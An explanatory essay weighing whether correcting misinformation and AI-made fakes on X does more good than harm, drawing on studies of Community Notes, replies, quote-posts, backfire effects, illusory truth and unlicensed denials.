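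The median AI-made video waited 11.3 hours for a volunteer to propose a note, compared with 9.1 hours for a miscaptioned one. If AI-made posts spread at the usual pace, more than half of their reposts come before anyone proposes a note, let alone before raters agree on one. Once volunteers had proposed notes, raters reached a verdict on at least one for 36% of AI-made videos and about 30% of other videos, perhaps because visible flaws in the picture can show that a video is AI-made. The difference was slight for images.

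Chrysidis and colleagues do not estimate how much a note slows the spread of an AI-made post. The closest evidence is Slaughter and colleagues' finding that reposts fell most when the note's writer had objected to altered media or misleading satire. They warn that this is only an association, and "altered" in 2023 included a lot of ordinary editing. They also found larger effects on posts with images or video than on posts with text alone. Chuai and colleagues reported the same pattern in their 2024 version, with falls of 64.4% and 53.9% respectively, but the published version is inconsistent on this point.

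X has since begun automatically attaching an existing note to other posts that contain the same image. For fakes, this could matter more than writing notes faster, because people repost old fakes. The first post of an AI-made picture may still spread widely before its note appears, but a copy posted a month later can have the note from the start, before most of its audience has seen it.

### Replies

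A person who replies to a fake doesn't have to wait for anyone's agreement, so the correction can appear within minutes. Some of its readers have already seen the fake because they opened the post. Others follow the person replying, and X can show them the reply in their feeds along with the false post. X's code drops a reply if the post it answers fails to load. It also ranks replies and reposts from accounts a user follows at three quarters of the score of those accounts' original posts, which limits this extra audience without removing it. Followers who first see a fake this way belong to B.

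People who correct false claims tend to have slightly more followers than the people they correct. In *Angry but Accurate*, Choi (2026) used an AI model to sort 264,737 tweets about COVID-19 into 195,922 that supported false claims and 68,815 that opposed them. The accounts that opposed the claims were older and had more followers, and their tweets were angrier and sadder. The differences are small. A randomly chosen opponent would have more followers than a randomly chosen supporter about 53% of the time. But there were almost three supporting tweets for every opposing one, so most of these falsehoods probably drew fewer corrections than endorsements.

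### What corrected authors do next

A correction can also affect what its target posts afterwards. In a Twitter field experiment, *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking* (2021), Mosleh, Martel and colleagues sent polite corrections to users who had posted flagrantly false tweets about politics. The corrected users then retweeted news that was "significantly lower in quality and higher in partisan slant", Mosleh told MIT News, and their retweets contained more toxic language. The tweets they wrote themselves did not change in these ways.

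In *Differential impact from individual versus collective misinformation tagging*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that notes did not have this effect. They followed 7,733 users whose posts had drawn either a reply citing the fact-checking site PolitiFact or a Community Note. After getting a reply, users immediately became about one percentage point less likely to share news from the other political side, and kept to more familiar topics. Users who got a note did neither. The replies were also more toxic than the notes, which may explain part of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because the corrections in Mosleh and colleagues' experiment were polite. Even a polite correction from another user may feel like an attack from the other side, while a note has the approval of people who usually disagree with each other.

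The largest study of people whose posts were corrected, *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026), first appeared in August of that year. It followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note, using posts whose notes X never displayed as the comparison. After a first note, users posted 0.1% less than the comparison group, with a margin of error of under three percentage points. There was also no overall change in the posts that an AI model judged misleading.

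Unlike the average account, accounts in the quarter that had posted the most misleading material beforehand published 10.2% more posts after a first note. This result held after a statistical correction for the fourteen characteristics tested. The same group also published 8.3% more misleading posts, but that result did not hold after the equivalent correction, so it is only suggestive. The misleading share of the group's output stayed about the same, so these users were posting more of everything. They may have been defying the note, or they may have been entering a busy period that the comparison group did not share.

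These results conflict less than they first appear to, because Mosleh and colleagues found harm in retweets but not in original posts, and Chuai, Renault and colleagues counted only original posts. Neither result is evidence of extra exposure to the corrected claim, so neither changes S, the extra uncorrected exposures that a correction causes. They point to a separate harm, the spread of other falsehoods. That harm may be smaller than 10.2% suggests, because each new post drew fewer reposts and replies in the first week after a note. If reposts per post fell by more than about 9% for the worst quarter, that would cancel the increase in posting.

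### Quote-posts and separate debunks

A quote-post shows the fake to the quoter's followers, many of whom have never seen it. X's ranking gives a quote the same weight as a reply, and a follower can tap through to the original and repost it without the comment. This is the most direct route from a correction to S. Pasting the fake's link into a group chat to warn friends is also a correction, but copying a link has the highest positive weight of any reaction Social Media Today lists. Describing the fake in words or posting a marked screenshot gives the software no signal about the original, and readers can repost only the correction.

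Standalone debunking posts have trouble reaching people who believe the falsehoods. *Debunking in a World of Tribes* (Zollo, Bessi and colleagues, 2015) examined 47,780 debunking posts on Facebook and the behavior of 54 million American users over five years. Only a small fraction of the people who usually read conspiracy pages interacted with the debunks. *Misinformation spreading on Facebook* (2017) reports that of 9,790,906 users who were active mainly on conspiracy pages, 117,736, or 1.2%, had ever commented on a debunking post. Those who did went on to like and comment on conspiracy posts more often than before.

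That increase is weak evidence of harm. Zollo and colleagues found that the people who answered debunks were often the most committed, and such users might have become more active anyway. The 1.2% is also based on comments, so it omits everyone who read a debunk without commenting. Still, most of the interaction came from people who already followed science pages and had little need of the correction. In the sum, a (the share of the claim's audience that the correction reaches) was probably small.

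A debunk that major news outlets carry can do better. In 2024 a rumour spread in Japan that people vaccinated against COVID-19 "shed" substances that sicken those around them. Posts about it rose 3.6-fold in the week that the autumn vaccination programme began. On 21 October the broadcaster NHK and other outlets reported a joint statement by three medical societies that such shedding does not happen. In *Asymmetric Decline Rather Than Backfire*, Seki, Murata and colleagues (2026) looked for backfire, defined as a rise in reposts of posts that endorsed the rumour.

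Seki and colleagues found that 19,081 users reposted posts endorsing shedding in the 20 days before the coverage, and 6,642 did in the 20 days after it. The number reposting denials fell much less, from 20,765 to 16,630. Because some decline was inevitable after such a surge, they also compared the 40 days after the coverage with the 40 days before the vaccination programme began. The number of users reposting endorsements fell from 20,845 to 8,495, while the number reposting denials rose from 5,925 to 17,419. Of 43,034 users, only 77 moved from mainly endorsing shedding to mainly denying it, while 15,071 stopped reposting endorsements and went quiet.

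The study has no comparison topic, so something other than the coverage could have caused the decline. X's data gave the time of each original post but not of its reposts, and Seki and colleagues could not separate hostile reposts from friendly ones. The number of users reposting endorsements in a 20-day period also recovered in December, from 3,566 to 4,803, which is another reason for caution. But the data showed no backfire, and one large enough to matter should have been visible.

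The rumour's reach may not have fallen, even though there was no backfire. Another 13,742 users who had reposted nothing about shedding in the weeks before the programme began later reposted denials, and some of their followers must have been hearing of shedding for the first time. As with the toilet-paper rumour, the correction could reduce sharing by believers and still expose more people to the claim. Whether that did any harm depends on e, the change in newcomers' belief, which cannot be measured from reposts.

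### Choosing a form

| Form | How X's ranking treats it | Who sees it | Effect on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attached note | No weight and no penalty | People who meet the post anyway | Raises a and P; a late note adds a little to B |
| Reply | As engagement | People who open the post, and some of the replier's followers | Raises a and B, and possibly S |
| Quote-post | As engagement | Mostly the quoter's followers | Raises B and S |
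| Separate post with no link or quote | No signal about the false post | Mostly the writer's followers | Raises B, and P if believers stop sharing |

The choice matters most for an obscure fake. Suppose an account with 500,000 followers quotes the clip that would reach 5,000 people if left alone, to call it fake. If a tenth of the followers see the quote, B is 50,000. If one in 500 of those viewers passes the clip to ten friends without the comment, S is 1,000, which creates 100 believers at the earlier rate. If the quote reaches one in twenty of the original audience, it removes only 25.

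Now suppose a note appears on the same post when 2,000 of its 5,000 views are still to come. If it lowers belief by 10 percentage points among those viewers, about 200 fewer people will believe the video. Even if the note attracts 13.6% more viewers, as the late notes did, that adds only 272 people, and nearly three quarters of them would have to believe the video despite the correction for the note to do net harm.

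Obscure posts seldom get notes because raters have to see a post before they can agree about it. The average noted post in Slaughter and colleagues' data was on track for nearly three million views. Someone who comes across a fake with 5,000 views can propose a note and wait, or report the post to the platform, which brings it no new viewers. Replying and quoting are quicker and more satisfying, but they can show the fake to people who would otherwise never have seen it.

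## Whether a correction strengthens belief in people who know the claim

The worked cases so far assume that a correction lowers belief among people who would have seen the claim anyway, usually by 10 percentage points. That drop is the d in the sum. If d were negative, a correction would do harm even if it exposed nobody new to the claim, and a note that a million viewers read under a fake would create believers. Psychologists call a rise in belief after a correction a backfire effect, and they have proposed that it could happen through a person's loyalties or through memory.

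### The worldview route

In a worldview backfire, the correction threatens something a person holds dear, such as loyalty to a party. The person looks for reasons to reject the correction, recalling old arguments or thinking up new ones. They then have more arguments for the claim in mind than before, so they believe it more firmly.

The best-known evidence is in Nyhan and Reifler's *When Corrections Fail* (2010). In autumn 2005 they asked 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest to read a mock news story in which President George W. Bush defended the invasion of Iraq. Some versions added that an official report had documented that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. The students then said whether they agreed that Iraq had possessed such weapons and hidden or destroyed them just before US troops arrived. Among conservatives, 32% agreed after the uncorrected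 story and 64% after the corrected one. Among the other students, agreement fell from 22% to 13%.

Only 33 of the students were conservatives, across both versions of the story, so the 64% represents at most nine people. Even at face value, the figures don't show that the correction harmed its audience as a whole. Belief rose 32 points among a quarter of the students and fell 9 points among the rest, a net rise of between one and two points.

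Nyhan and Reifler repeated the experiment the following spring with a simpler story and a simpler question, and this time the correction made conservatives less likely to believe in the weapons. They suggest that the Bush administration had by then moved away from weapons as its reason for the war, that conservatives cared less about the issue, or that the new wording made the difference. They also attributed the story to The New York Times for some readers and to Fox News for others, in case distrust of the source explained the backfire. The source made no detectable difference, although with 197 students they could easily have missed a modest one. They reported backfire in other experiments in the same paper, so the reversal on Iraq doesn't undermine all their evidence.

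Wood and Porter's *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2016) tested for backfire in five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, including polarised ones where it seemed most likely. No correction strengthened belief in the false claim. Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that the corrections moved beliefs significantly towards the facts on 85% of the issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives.

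An early version of the study found one backfire, on Iraqi weapons, but according to Poynter (2016) it depended on the wording of the question. Nyhan and Reifler's original question combined several claims in one sentence: an active weapons programme, the ability to produce weapons, large stockpiles and their last-minute disappearance. A student who accepted that there were no stockpiles but still thought Saddam Hussein could have made weapons had no good way to answer it.

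### Apparent backfire from unreliable questions

People asked the same question three weeks apart often give different answers even if they have learned nothing in between, and some of those answers will move towards the false claim. If a researcher has corrected the claim in the meantime, this ordinary variation can make it look as if the correction strengthened the belief.

Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, measured the reliability of belief ratings in two experiments, with 388 and 532 people. Participants rated 21 false claims and 21 true ones from 0 to 10. About half of them read a correction of about 60 words after each false claim, and everyone rated the claims again three weeks later. The researchers counted a backfire whenever a person's belief in a false claim rose by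 two points or more.

For the average claim, belief rose enough to meet that definition in 12.7% of corrected people in the first experiment and 14.1% in the second. Among people who had read no correction, it rose by as much in 24.0% and 24.8% of cases, so corrections roughly halved the rate of such rises. Without this comparison group, the rises among corrected people could be mistaken for a backfire. The rate was not significantly higher with a correction than without one for any of the 21 claims.

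The backfire rate among corrected people ranged from about 3% to 34% across claims, and the strongest predictor was the reliability of the question. Swire-Thompson and colleagues measured reliability by how closely the uncorrected group's second answers matched its first. Reliability correlated with the backfire rate at −0.61 in one experiment and −0.73 in the other, so the questions people answered least consistently tended to produce the most apparent backfire. Claims that participants considered important did not backfire more often. An earlier review of 72 measures from 31 studies found a similar pattern. Half of the measures used a single question, but those accounted for 81% of the reported backfires.

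These results don't rule out worldview backfire, because Swire-Thompson and colleagues did not measure whether people felt threatened or argued back, and they recruited ordinary online volunteers rather than committed conspiracy theorists. But a committed believer who becomes more committed does not add to the number of believers. If the effect exists among such people, the harm would come from what they do next, such as sharing the claim more often. The heaviest posters of misleading material on X posted more after a first community note, but it is unclear whether the note was the cause.

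### The familiarity route

Familiarity can strengthen belief regardless of what a person cares about. Swire-Thompson and colleagues give the example of a message saying that the COVID-19 vaccine will not alter your DNA. Reading it pairs "vaccine" with "DNA" once more, so the link takes less effort to process next time, and people tend to treat that ease as a sign of truth. They also forget the "not" sooner than the claim. Some weeks later, the idea feels familiar, they no longer remember that it came from a denial, and they conclude that it must be at least partly true. Researchers have reported a comparable failure in language models trained on documents marked as false.

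The first half of this account has strong support. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. Hasher and colleagues were among the first to demonstrate it, in 1977, using statements such as the false claim that divorce exists only in technically advanced societies. According to *That's just like, your opinion, man*, people who rated a mixture of old and new statements two and four weeks later gave the old ones higher ratings, whether they were true or false.

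*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After adjusting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, it estimated the effect at g = 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. g is the gap between the average truth ratings of repeated and new statements, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings vary. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average repeated statement would be rated above 64% of new ones, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

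The effect varied a good deal between studies, partly because of differences in the first encounter, such as whether people then had any cue that the statement was true or false. The estimate is also approximate. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021) planned a similar meta-analysis for *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, but gave up because too many of the older papers left out the necessary figures.

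For a correction to backfire, people must remember the claim long enough after forgetting the correction that they end up believing it more than if they had never been corrected. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence on the effects of repetition. Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues (2005), in *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations*, repeatedly told older adults that certain claims were false. This helped them remember the claims as false at first, but made them more likely to remember the claims as true after three days. The experiments had no group that encountered the claims without a warning, so they suggest that many warnings can be worse than few, but don't show whether warning people was worse than saying nothing.

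The most cited evidence for familiarity backfire is an unpublished 2007 manuscript by the same team. According to Swire-Thompson and colleagues, people who read a leaflet contrasting vaccine myths with facts had less favourable attitudes to vaccines afterwards than people who never saw the leaflet. The comparison group had seen neither the myths nor the corrections, so the study can't separate their effects. The leaflet might have helped people who had already heard the myths.

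Swire and colleagues (2017) corrected a range of myths, some briefly and some in detail, and measured belief at intervals from immediately afterwards to three weeks later. According to Nibat, Trendel and colleagues (2026), in *Familiarity backfire effects?*, the corrections lost strength and belief in the myths partly recovered, but there was no backfire. People do seem to forget corrections, although this moves them back towards their earlier beliefs, not past them.

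Nibat and colleagues list fifteen earlier studies of familiarity backfire, of which six reported it, seven did not and two had mixed results. The positive studies deserve less weight than their number suggests, since at least two had no uncorrected comparison group. One positive study found backfire from three formats of vaccine correction, but Ullrich Ecker and colleagues found none when they tried the same formats in 2023.

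### Repetition against a label

In a pilot study by Nibat and colleagues, 69% of 301 managers had heard that correcting a false story could backfire. The team then ran five experiments with 4,337 people to compare the effect of repeating a false story with the effect of labelling it. Most of the stories, such as the rumour that Corona brewery workers urinate into the beer, came from the fact-checking site Snopes.

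In the basic design, participants read a set of stories, did an unrelated task, and then rated the same stories mixed with new ones on a scale from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate). Some saw the false stories without a label. Others saw a label saying that independent fact-checkers had found the stories "false", or a weaker one saying that fact-checkers "disputed" them. The table gives the average ratings of false stories.

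| Experiment | When people saw the label | New, no label | Repeated, no label | Repeated, "disputed" | Repeated, "false" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | While rating | 2.24 | 2.40 | 2.22 | 1.81 |
| 2, well-known brands | While rating | 2.21 | 2.51 | 2.30 | 2.09 |
| 2, invented brands | While rating | 2.28 | 2.51 | 2.37 | 2.07 |
| 3 | Earlier, at the second of three viewings | 2.14 | 2.33 | Not tested | 1.85 |
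| 4 | Earlier, at the first of two viewings | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.05 | 1.77 |

Repetition alone raised belief by 0.15 to 0.30 points. The "false" label more than offset this every time, so people believed stories they had seen before less than new ones. The third experiment is the hardest test of whether a correction can strengthen belief through familiarity, because participants had already seen each repeated story twice and rated it with no label in view. In the fourth, the label appeared the first time people saw a story. A fifth experiment repeated that design with a three-day delay, and both labels still brought belief below the level for new stories.

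The "disputed" label is the most worrying one, and the right comparison for judging it depends on how the correction reaches people. A label on the fake itself appears during a viewing that would have happened anyway, so it should be compared with a repeated viewing without a label. By that comparison, even the "disputed" label lowered belief in every experiment that tested it. But a separate article or post repeats the claim to people who have already seen the fake, so the fairer test is whether the correction offsets that extra repetition. The "disputed" label only roughly offset it. In the second experiment, belief was 0.09 points higher than for new stories, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A vague standalone correction may therefore achieve very little.

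The format of a correction seems to matter less than its clarity. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) compared formats across four experiments and found that format made little difference.

### What remains after a correction

Continued influence is the effect a false claim still has on people's reasoning after it has been corrected. In a 1981 study, people who did not believe that McDonald's meat contained worms still had a lower opinion of eating there.

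Nibat and colleagues found the same pattern. In their second experiment, people who read no stories rated well-known brands 5.45 on average on a scale from 1 to 7. People who had read a repeated false story about a well-known brand rated it 3.87, and those who also saw a "false" label rated it 3.88. For invented brands, the averages were 4.63 without a story, 3.33 with one, and 3.60 with the story and the label, so the label recovered about a fifth of the loss. Some of the gap probably arose because the first group rated a plain list of names, while the others rated each brand directly beneath a negative story about it. Still, the label clearly did much more to correct belief than to restore the brand's reputation. A politician's reputation could likewise suffer even if voters accept that a clip is fake.

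Continued influence is easy to confuse with backfire. Suppose 20 people in 100 would believe a claim without having heard it, a fake raises this to 60, and a correction lowers it to 40. The fake's influence continues, because 20 more people believe the claim than would have without the fake. But the correction reduced belief, because silence would have left 60 believers. It would have backfired only if it had left more than 60.

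This confusion lies behind an often-cited 2023 meta-analysis, in which Chan and Albarracín concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science were, on average, unsuccessful. Their estimate, which they later revised after finding coding errors, was 0.11 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. In *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) attributed this result to the pooling of two different effects. The amount a correction reduced belief counted as positive, and the amount of the false claim's influence that remained counted as negative. In the example above, that means averaging plus 20 and minus 20 and reporting zero.

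*Meaningless Means #4* (Simmons, 2025) analyses two effects separately and finds that corrections reduced belief by 0.48 standard deviations, while 0.39 of the false claims' influence remained. Simmons compares averaging the two effects to averaging the five pounds a dieter lost with the five the dieter still wanted to lose, which would make the diet look useless. Using a different statistical model, Chan and Albarracín put the reduction in belief at 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.50.

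Chan and Albarracín defend the pooled figure in their reply to Butler and colleagues, saying that "debunking" ordinarily means disproving a misconception, not merely weakening it, so any belief in it that remains should count against a correction. That is a reasonable standard for judging whether a correction repairs all the damage, but the wrong one for choosing between a correction and silence, because silence repairs none of it.

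Chan and Albarracín's second argument matters more for the size of d. The published correction effects look lopsided, as though researchers tended not to publish experiments in which corrections failed. The studies of lingering influence look lopsided the other way, and Chan and Albarracín trust the combined set more because it is more symmetrical. But two opposite biases can make a graph symmetrical without making the combined average useful. The better conclusion is that 0.39 is probably somewhat too high.

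Subtracting the illusory truth effect from this figure would also be a mistake, although the two are about the same size. The experiments compared people who had read the false claim and a correction with people who had read only the claim, or with the same people before the correction. The figure therefore already includes any harm the correction did by repeating the claim.

### From standard deviations to believers

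In the sum, d is a drop in the chance of believing, so the effect has to be converted from standard deviations to percentage points. If belief follows a bell curve and anyone above a certain point on it counts as a believer, the conversion depends on how many people believed the claim beforehand. A shift of 0.39 standard deviations lowers belief by about 15 points if half of those exposed believed the claim, about 9 (close to the 10 in the worked cases) if a fifth did, and about 3 if a twentieth did.

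The last figure matters for crude or implausible fakes. In the invented viral case, the correction reached equal numbers of newcomers and people who would have seen the fake anyway, so the break-even e (the rise in newcomers' belief at which harm equals good) was the same as d. With a fake that few people would believe, the break-even falls from 10 points to 3. A correction can still do more good than harm, but it has fewer believers to win back, and a smaller rise in newcomers' belief is enough to cancel the benefit.

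## Whether a correction plants a claim in people who had not heard it

Most experiments on backfire tested people who had already heard the claim. People who first hear it from the correction might react differently. The case for silence about obscure fakes depends on e, the amount by which the correction changes these newcomers' chance of believing the claim. For the hypothetical fake with 5,000 viewers, the break-even e was about 1 in 80,000.

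### Why a denial might mislead a newcomer

Ecker and colleagues point out that the first encounter with a claim adds more familiarity than any later one. A fact-check therefore increases familiarity much more for a newcomer than for someone who has already seen the fake ten times. If familiarity makes claims feel true, corrections should do the most harm to newcomers.

A denial can also give people who had not heard a claim some evidence that somebody believes it, because people seldom deny things that nobody has suggested. The title of a study of newspaper headlines, *Diana Was Not Involved in the 9/11 Terrorist Attacks!*, is true, but a reader who had never connected Diana with the attacks might now wonder who did.

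Denying a cause carries a further risk. Suppose a football club leaves its star player out of an important match, and the chairman says that a failed drug test was not the reason. Readers have heard only one explanation, and the chairman has ruled it out. Some may settle on the drug test anyway, because people dislike leaving an event unexplained.

### Denying something nobody had mentioned

Psychologists call a denial licensed if it counters something the listener has already heard or would readily assume, such as a stereotype, and unlicensed otherwise. The distinction draws on work by Mayo, Schul and Burnstein (2004), who studied simple negations in Hebrew to learn why some messages are easier to negate than others. An unlicensed denial may take more effort to understand because the listener has to work out why the speaker raised the subject, and that effort could fix the denied idea in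 memory.

In *Correcting the unknown*, Autry and Duarte (2021) tested this with short stories. Only some readers learned that a character had seen a blue car. The story then said the car was not blue, said it was red, or did not mention its colour. The researchers counted how often readers mentioned the blue car when answering open-ended questions. The denial reduced mentions among readers who had already read about the blue car, but increased them among those who had not.

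The increase among newcomers was statistically significant in the first experiment, which used one passage, but not in the second, which used six. The effect may therefore have come from the passage used in the first. Some of the denied details were also trivial, such as a table that was "not square". Readers may reasonably suspect that the writer had a reason for including such an odd remark.

Thomas and Autry (2024), in *Unlicensed Corrections Violate the Gricean Maxims of Communication*, tested text messages about the meanings of unfamiliar words. People who saw only an unexplained denial of a wrong meaning used that meaning significantly more than people who had seen nothing about the word. Thomas and Autry suggest that such denials break the maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice, under which listeners expect speakers to say only what is relevant. Someone told out of the blue that a word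 does not mean "ladder" would presumably assume the speaker had a reason to mention ladders.

This is an extreme test because people who know nothing about a new word are unlikely to guess one particular wrong meaning, while people who have read the denial have that meaning in mind and little other information. People new to a fake video of a politician usually know something about the politician already. Most fact-checks also explain that a fake is circulating before they deny what it shows. If a politician simply announces "I am not joining Reform UK", people who haven't heard the claim have to guess why.

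### Claims that almost nobody knew

Ecker and colleagues tested this more directly in three experiments with 1,718 people. They asked a separate group how familiar and believable 48 claims were, then kept six false and six true ones that hardly anyone knew, such as the true claim that Scotland's national animal is the unicorn.

In the first experiment, one group saw the claims as social media posts. A second group saw only fact-checks, which repeated each claim with a "TRUE" or "FALSE" tag and no explanation. A third saw the posts and then the fact-checks, and a fourth saw neither. A week later, everyone answered questions that didn't state the claims but were designed to reveal whether people reasoned as if the claims were true. They rated their belief in each claim only afterward, because asking people whether they believe a claim also exposes them to it.

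The relevant comparison here is between people who saw only fact-checks and people who saw nothing. The second experiment repeated this comparison with more people. In the third, participants also had to memorise an easy or hard pattern of dots while reading each fact-check. The table gives average acceptance of the false claims after a week, on a scale from 0 (lowest) to 10 (highest).

| Experiment | Reasoning, unexposed | Reasoning, fact-check only | Belief, unexposed | Belief, fact-check only |
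|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.06 | 5.40 | 4.38 | 4.39 |
| 2 | 5.01 | 4.99 | 4.29 | 3.99 |
| 3, easy pattern | 5.11 | 4.74 | 4.52 | 4.02 |
| 3, hard pattern | 5.11 | 5.08 | 4.52 | 4.16 |

The first experiment found a small but statistically significant backfire in reasoning, though not in stated belief. The second did not find one. In the third, the fact-check left newcomers with the easy pattern scoring significantly lower on both measures than people who had never heard the claim. Newcomers with the hard pattern did not differ significantly from that unexposed group on either measure. Ecker and colleagues calculated that the reasoning scores across all three experiments were about nine times as likely if the fact-checks had no effect as if they had one.

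The protection a fact-check gives people new to a claim mostly fades within a week. In the second experiment, people who rated the claims about a minute after reading the fact-checks had an average belief of 2.37, against 4.29 in the unexposed group. Those who waited a week averaged 3.99.

Two features of the design may have made the fact-checks look safer than they are. First, Ecker and colleagues recruited the unexposed group separately and tested it once, while between 16% and 32% of the people due to return after a week did not. Those who came back may have been more careful readers. Second, the researchers excluded claims that seemed very easy or very hard to believe, so even unexposed people half believed the false ones, and the fact-checks had a lot of room to lower that belief. People who haven't seen a deepfake of a particular event have much less belief in it for a correction to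 reduce.

When Nibat and colleagues labeled a story "false" at its first appearance, participants likewise ended up believing it less than new stories, though some may already have heard the stories elsewhere.

### Denials that readers doubt

In 2023 Prike and colleagues returned to unlicensed denials in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, with 1,156 people in three experiments. They wrote short news reports about invented events, including the footballer's absence, and chose those in which test readers did not find a denial odd. Each denial ruled out a cause without offering another.

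In the first experiment, 276 people answered questions in their own words soon after reading. They did not mention the denied cause significantly more often after reading only a denial than after reading a report that left it out. The second experiment used rating scales with 604 people. Those tested immediately relied on the false cause less after reading a denial than after reading nothing about it. Those tested a week later showed no difference, and the data were about twelve times as likely if the denial had no effect as if it had one.

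The third experiment, with 276 people, compared denials that readers had reason to doubt with more trustworthy ones. In one of the doubtful denials, a city spokesperson said that a budget overrun had nothing to do with the cost of a sports stadium. The more trustworthy denials concerned a house fire and a car crash. When people answered in their own words, the doubtful denials backfired. One participant reasoned that officials had ruled out the sports arena, "so it is probably due to the sports arena". On the rating scales, the doubtful denials did not change reliance on the false cause, while the trustworthy ones lowered it by about half a standard deviation.

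There were only two doubtful reports and two trustworthy ones, so the difference could come from the stories themselves. The explanation is plausible, though, and Prike and colleagues note that distrusting a self-serving denial may be rational. This is a problem for victims of fakes, such as George Freeman, who always have an interest in denying them. An independent fact-checker has less to gain, and one who traces the original footage also tells people new to the claim where the video came from.

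### Open questions and rating scales

Autry and Duarte, and Prike and colleagues, both found backfires in answers people gave in their own words. Someone who has never read about a blue car is unlikely to mention one, so unexposed people's scores start near zero and have little room to fall. Rating scales present the idea to everyone, including people who would not have thought of it, so scores can move either way. In an undergraduate thesis, *Negation and The Backfire Effect*, Fowler (2026) also attributes some of the conflict in this research to the lack of a common method.

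Rating scales and open questions also measure different harms. Rating scales come closer to measuring the belief counted in the sum. Neither Ecker and colleagues' direct ratings of belief nor Prike and colleagues' rating scales showed a backfire. Open questions measure whether an idea comes to mind without prompting, which can do damage even if nobody believes the idea. Cara Hunter's party feared this kind of association, which ratings of whether the video was real would not have detected.

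Ecker and colleagues raise a similar concern about framing. An official who says there are "no plans for a carbon tax" may convince people that no tax is coming, but the word "tax" may still lead some of them to see climate policy as a threat to their money.

### What the experiments can exclude

A study can fail to detect backfire even when e is above zero. Suppose researchers ask 100 newcomers and 100 unexposed people whether a claim is true, and half of each group say yes. The 95% margin of error on the difference is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or about 14 percentage points. The correction could have made newcomers about 14 points more likely to believe the claim and still produced this result, and that is more than the 10-point break-even for the invented viral fake. If only one person in twenty said yes, the margin would still be about 6 points.

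Ecker and colleagues could detect smaller effects because they averaged each person's answers to several questions and ran three experiments, which together are more precise than one. Across the three experiments, the average reasoning score was 5.01 among newcomers and 5.06 among unexposed people. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of 0.20 points to a rise of 0.10. The standard deviation of scores was about one point, so the largest rise within that interval is about 0.1 standard deviations. Using the distracted readers from the third experiment, who had the hard pattern, raises this limit to about 0.2. Prike and colleagues' one-week test on rating scales gives a limit of about 0.1.

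If belief follows a bell curve, these limits convert into percentage points as follows.

| Newcomers who would call the claim true without a correction | Largest rise left open, 0.1 standard deviations | Largest rise left open, 0.2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 points | 6 points |
| 5% | 1 point | 2.4 points |
| 1% | 0.3 points | 0.7 points |

The last row is the least certain, because Ecker and colleagues avoided claims that hardly anyone would believe. Even so, every figure is below the 10-point break-even for the viral fake. If only 5% of a viral fake's audience believes it, the break-even falls to about 3 points. Newcomers are unlikely to believe such a fake more often than people who have watched it, so the rows for 5% and 1% apply, and both are below 3 points. The experiments therefore support correcting claims that many people have seen, at least when newcomers have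 no strong reason to distrust the source of the correction.

The experiments cannot settle the case of the obscure fake. A rise of 0.3 points is about 1 newcomer in 330, which is about 240 times the break-even of 1 in 80,000. They also cannot settle Hunter's case, though only narrowly, since its break-even was 1 in 450. They offer better support to the local newspaper, whose break-even was 1 in 90, or 1.1 points, provided that only about 1% of its other readers would have believed the fake without reading about it.

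An average change of zero can also hide harm. Some people who have never heard a claim call it true only because a researcher asks them and they have to guess. If a correction talks ten of them out of their guess and convinces ten others that the claim is true, the experiment shows no effect. Outside the laboratory, these changes don't cancel out. Nobody asks for the guesses there, so removing them prevents no harm, but the people who now believe the claim can act on it and tell others.

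Neither Ecker and colleagues nor Prike and colleagues waited longer than a week to measure belief, so their studies also leave longer-term effects untested. Within that week, the correction's benefit to people new to the claim had largely disappeared. Nothing in the results suggests that belief would keep rising above the level among people who were never exposed, but a rise of a fraction of a point after several months would be very hard to detect.

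With the obscure fake, the outcome depends on a tiny minority of the people who first hear the claim from the correction. If 1 in 100 of the 2 million distrusts the outlet, and 1 in 100 of those takes its denial as confirmation, the article creates 200 believers and removes 25. If only 1 in 1,000 of the distrustful readers takes the denial that way, the article creates 20 believers, and the total falls slightly.

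A newsroom has more control over the number of newcomers than over e. Suppose an unpromoted fact-check on its website reaches 2,000 newcomers and the same 250 people who had seen the fake. The break-even rises from 1 in 80,000 to 1 in 80, or about 1.3 points. That is above the 1-point limit for attentive readers when 5% of newcomers would have believed the claim anyway, so the experiments would support publishing.

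## Correcting AI-made images, voices and video

Ecker, Prike and their colleagues tested written corrections of written claims. A fact-checker can identify a written claim in a few words, but a correction of a fake video often shows the clip again so that readers know which one is fake. Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026), a fact-check of AI-made videos of fighting robots, embeds playable copies from YouTube, Facebook and TikTok, each linked to a page where the reader can share the original. Showing robot fights to more people does little harm, but some new viewers of a fake confession may hold it against the person shown even after reading that it is fake.

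### Judging guilt from a video labelled as fake

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments. In the second, 275 Americans watched what looked like a secretly filmed video of John Carter, a fictional local official, admitting he had taken a bribe. Some saw a real recording of an actor, and others saw a deepfake with a different actor's face. A control group saw the real recording with slot-machine noise over the incriminating words. Before the video, some people read a specific warning that it "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", and some read only a generic reminder that deepfakes exist. Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

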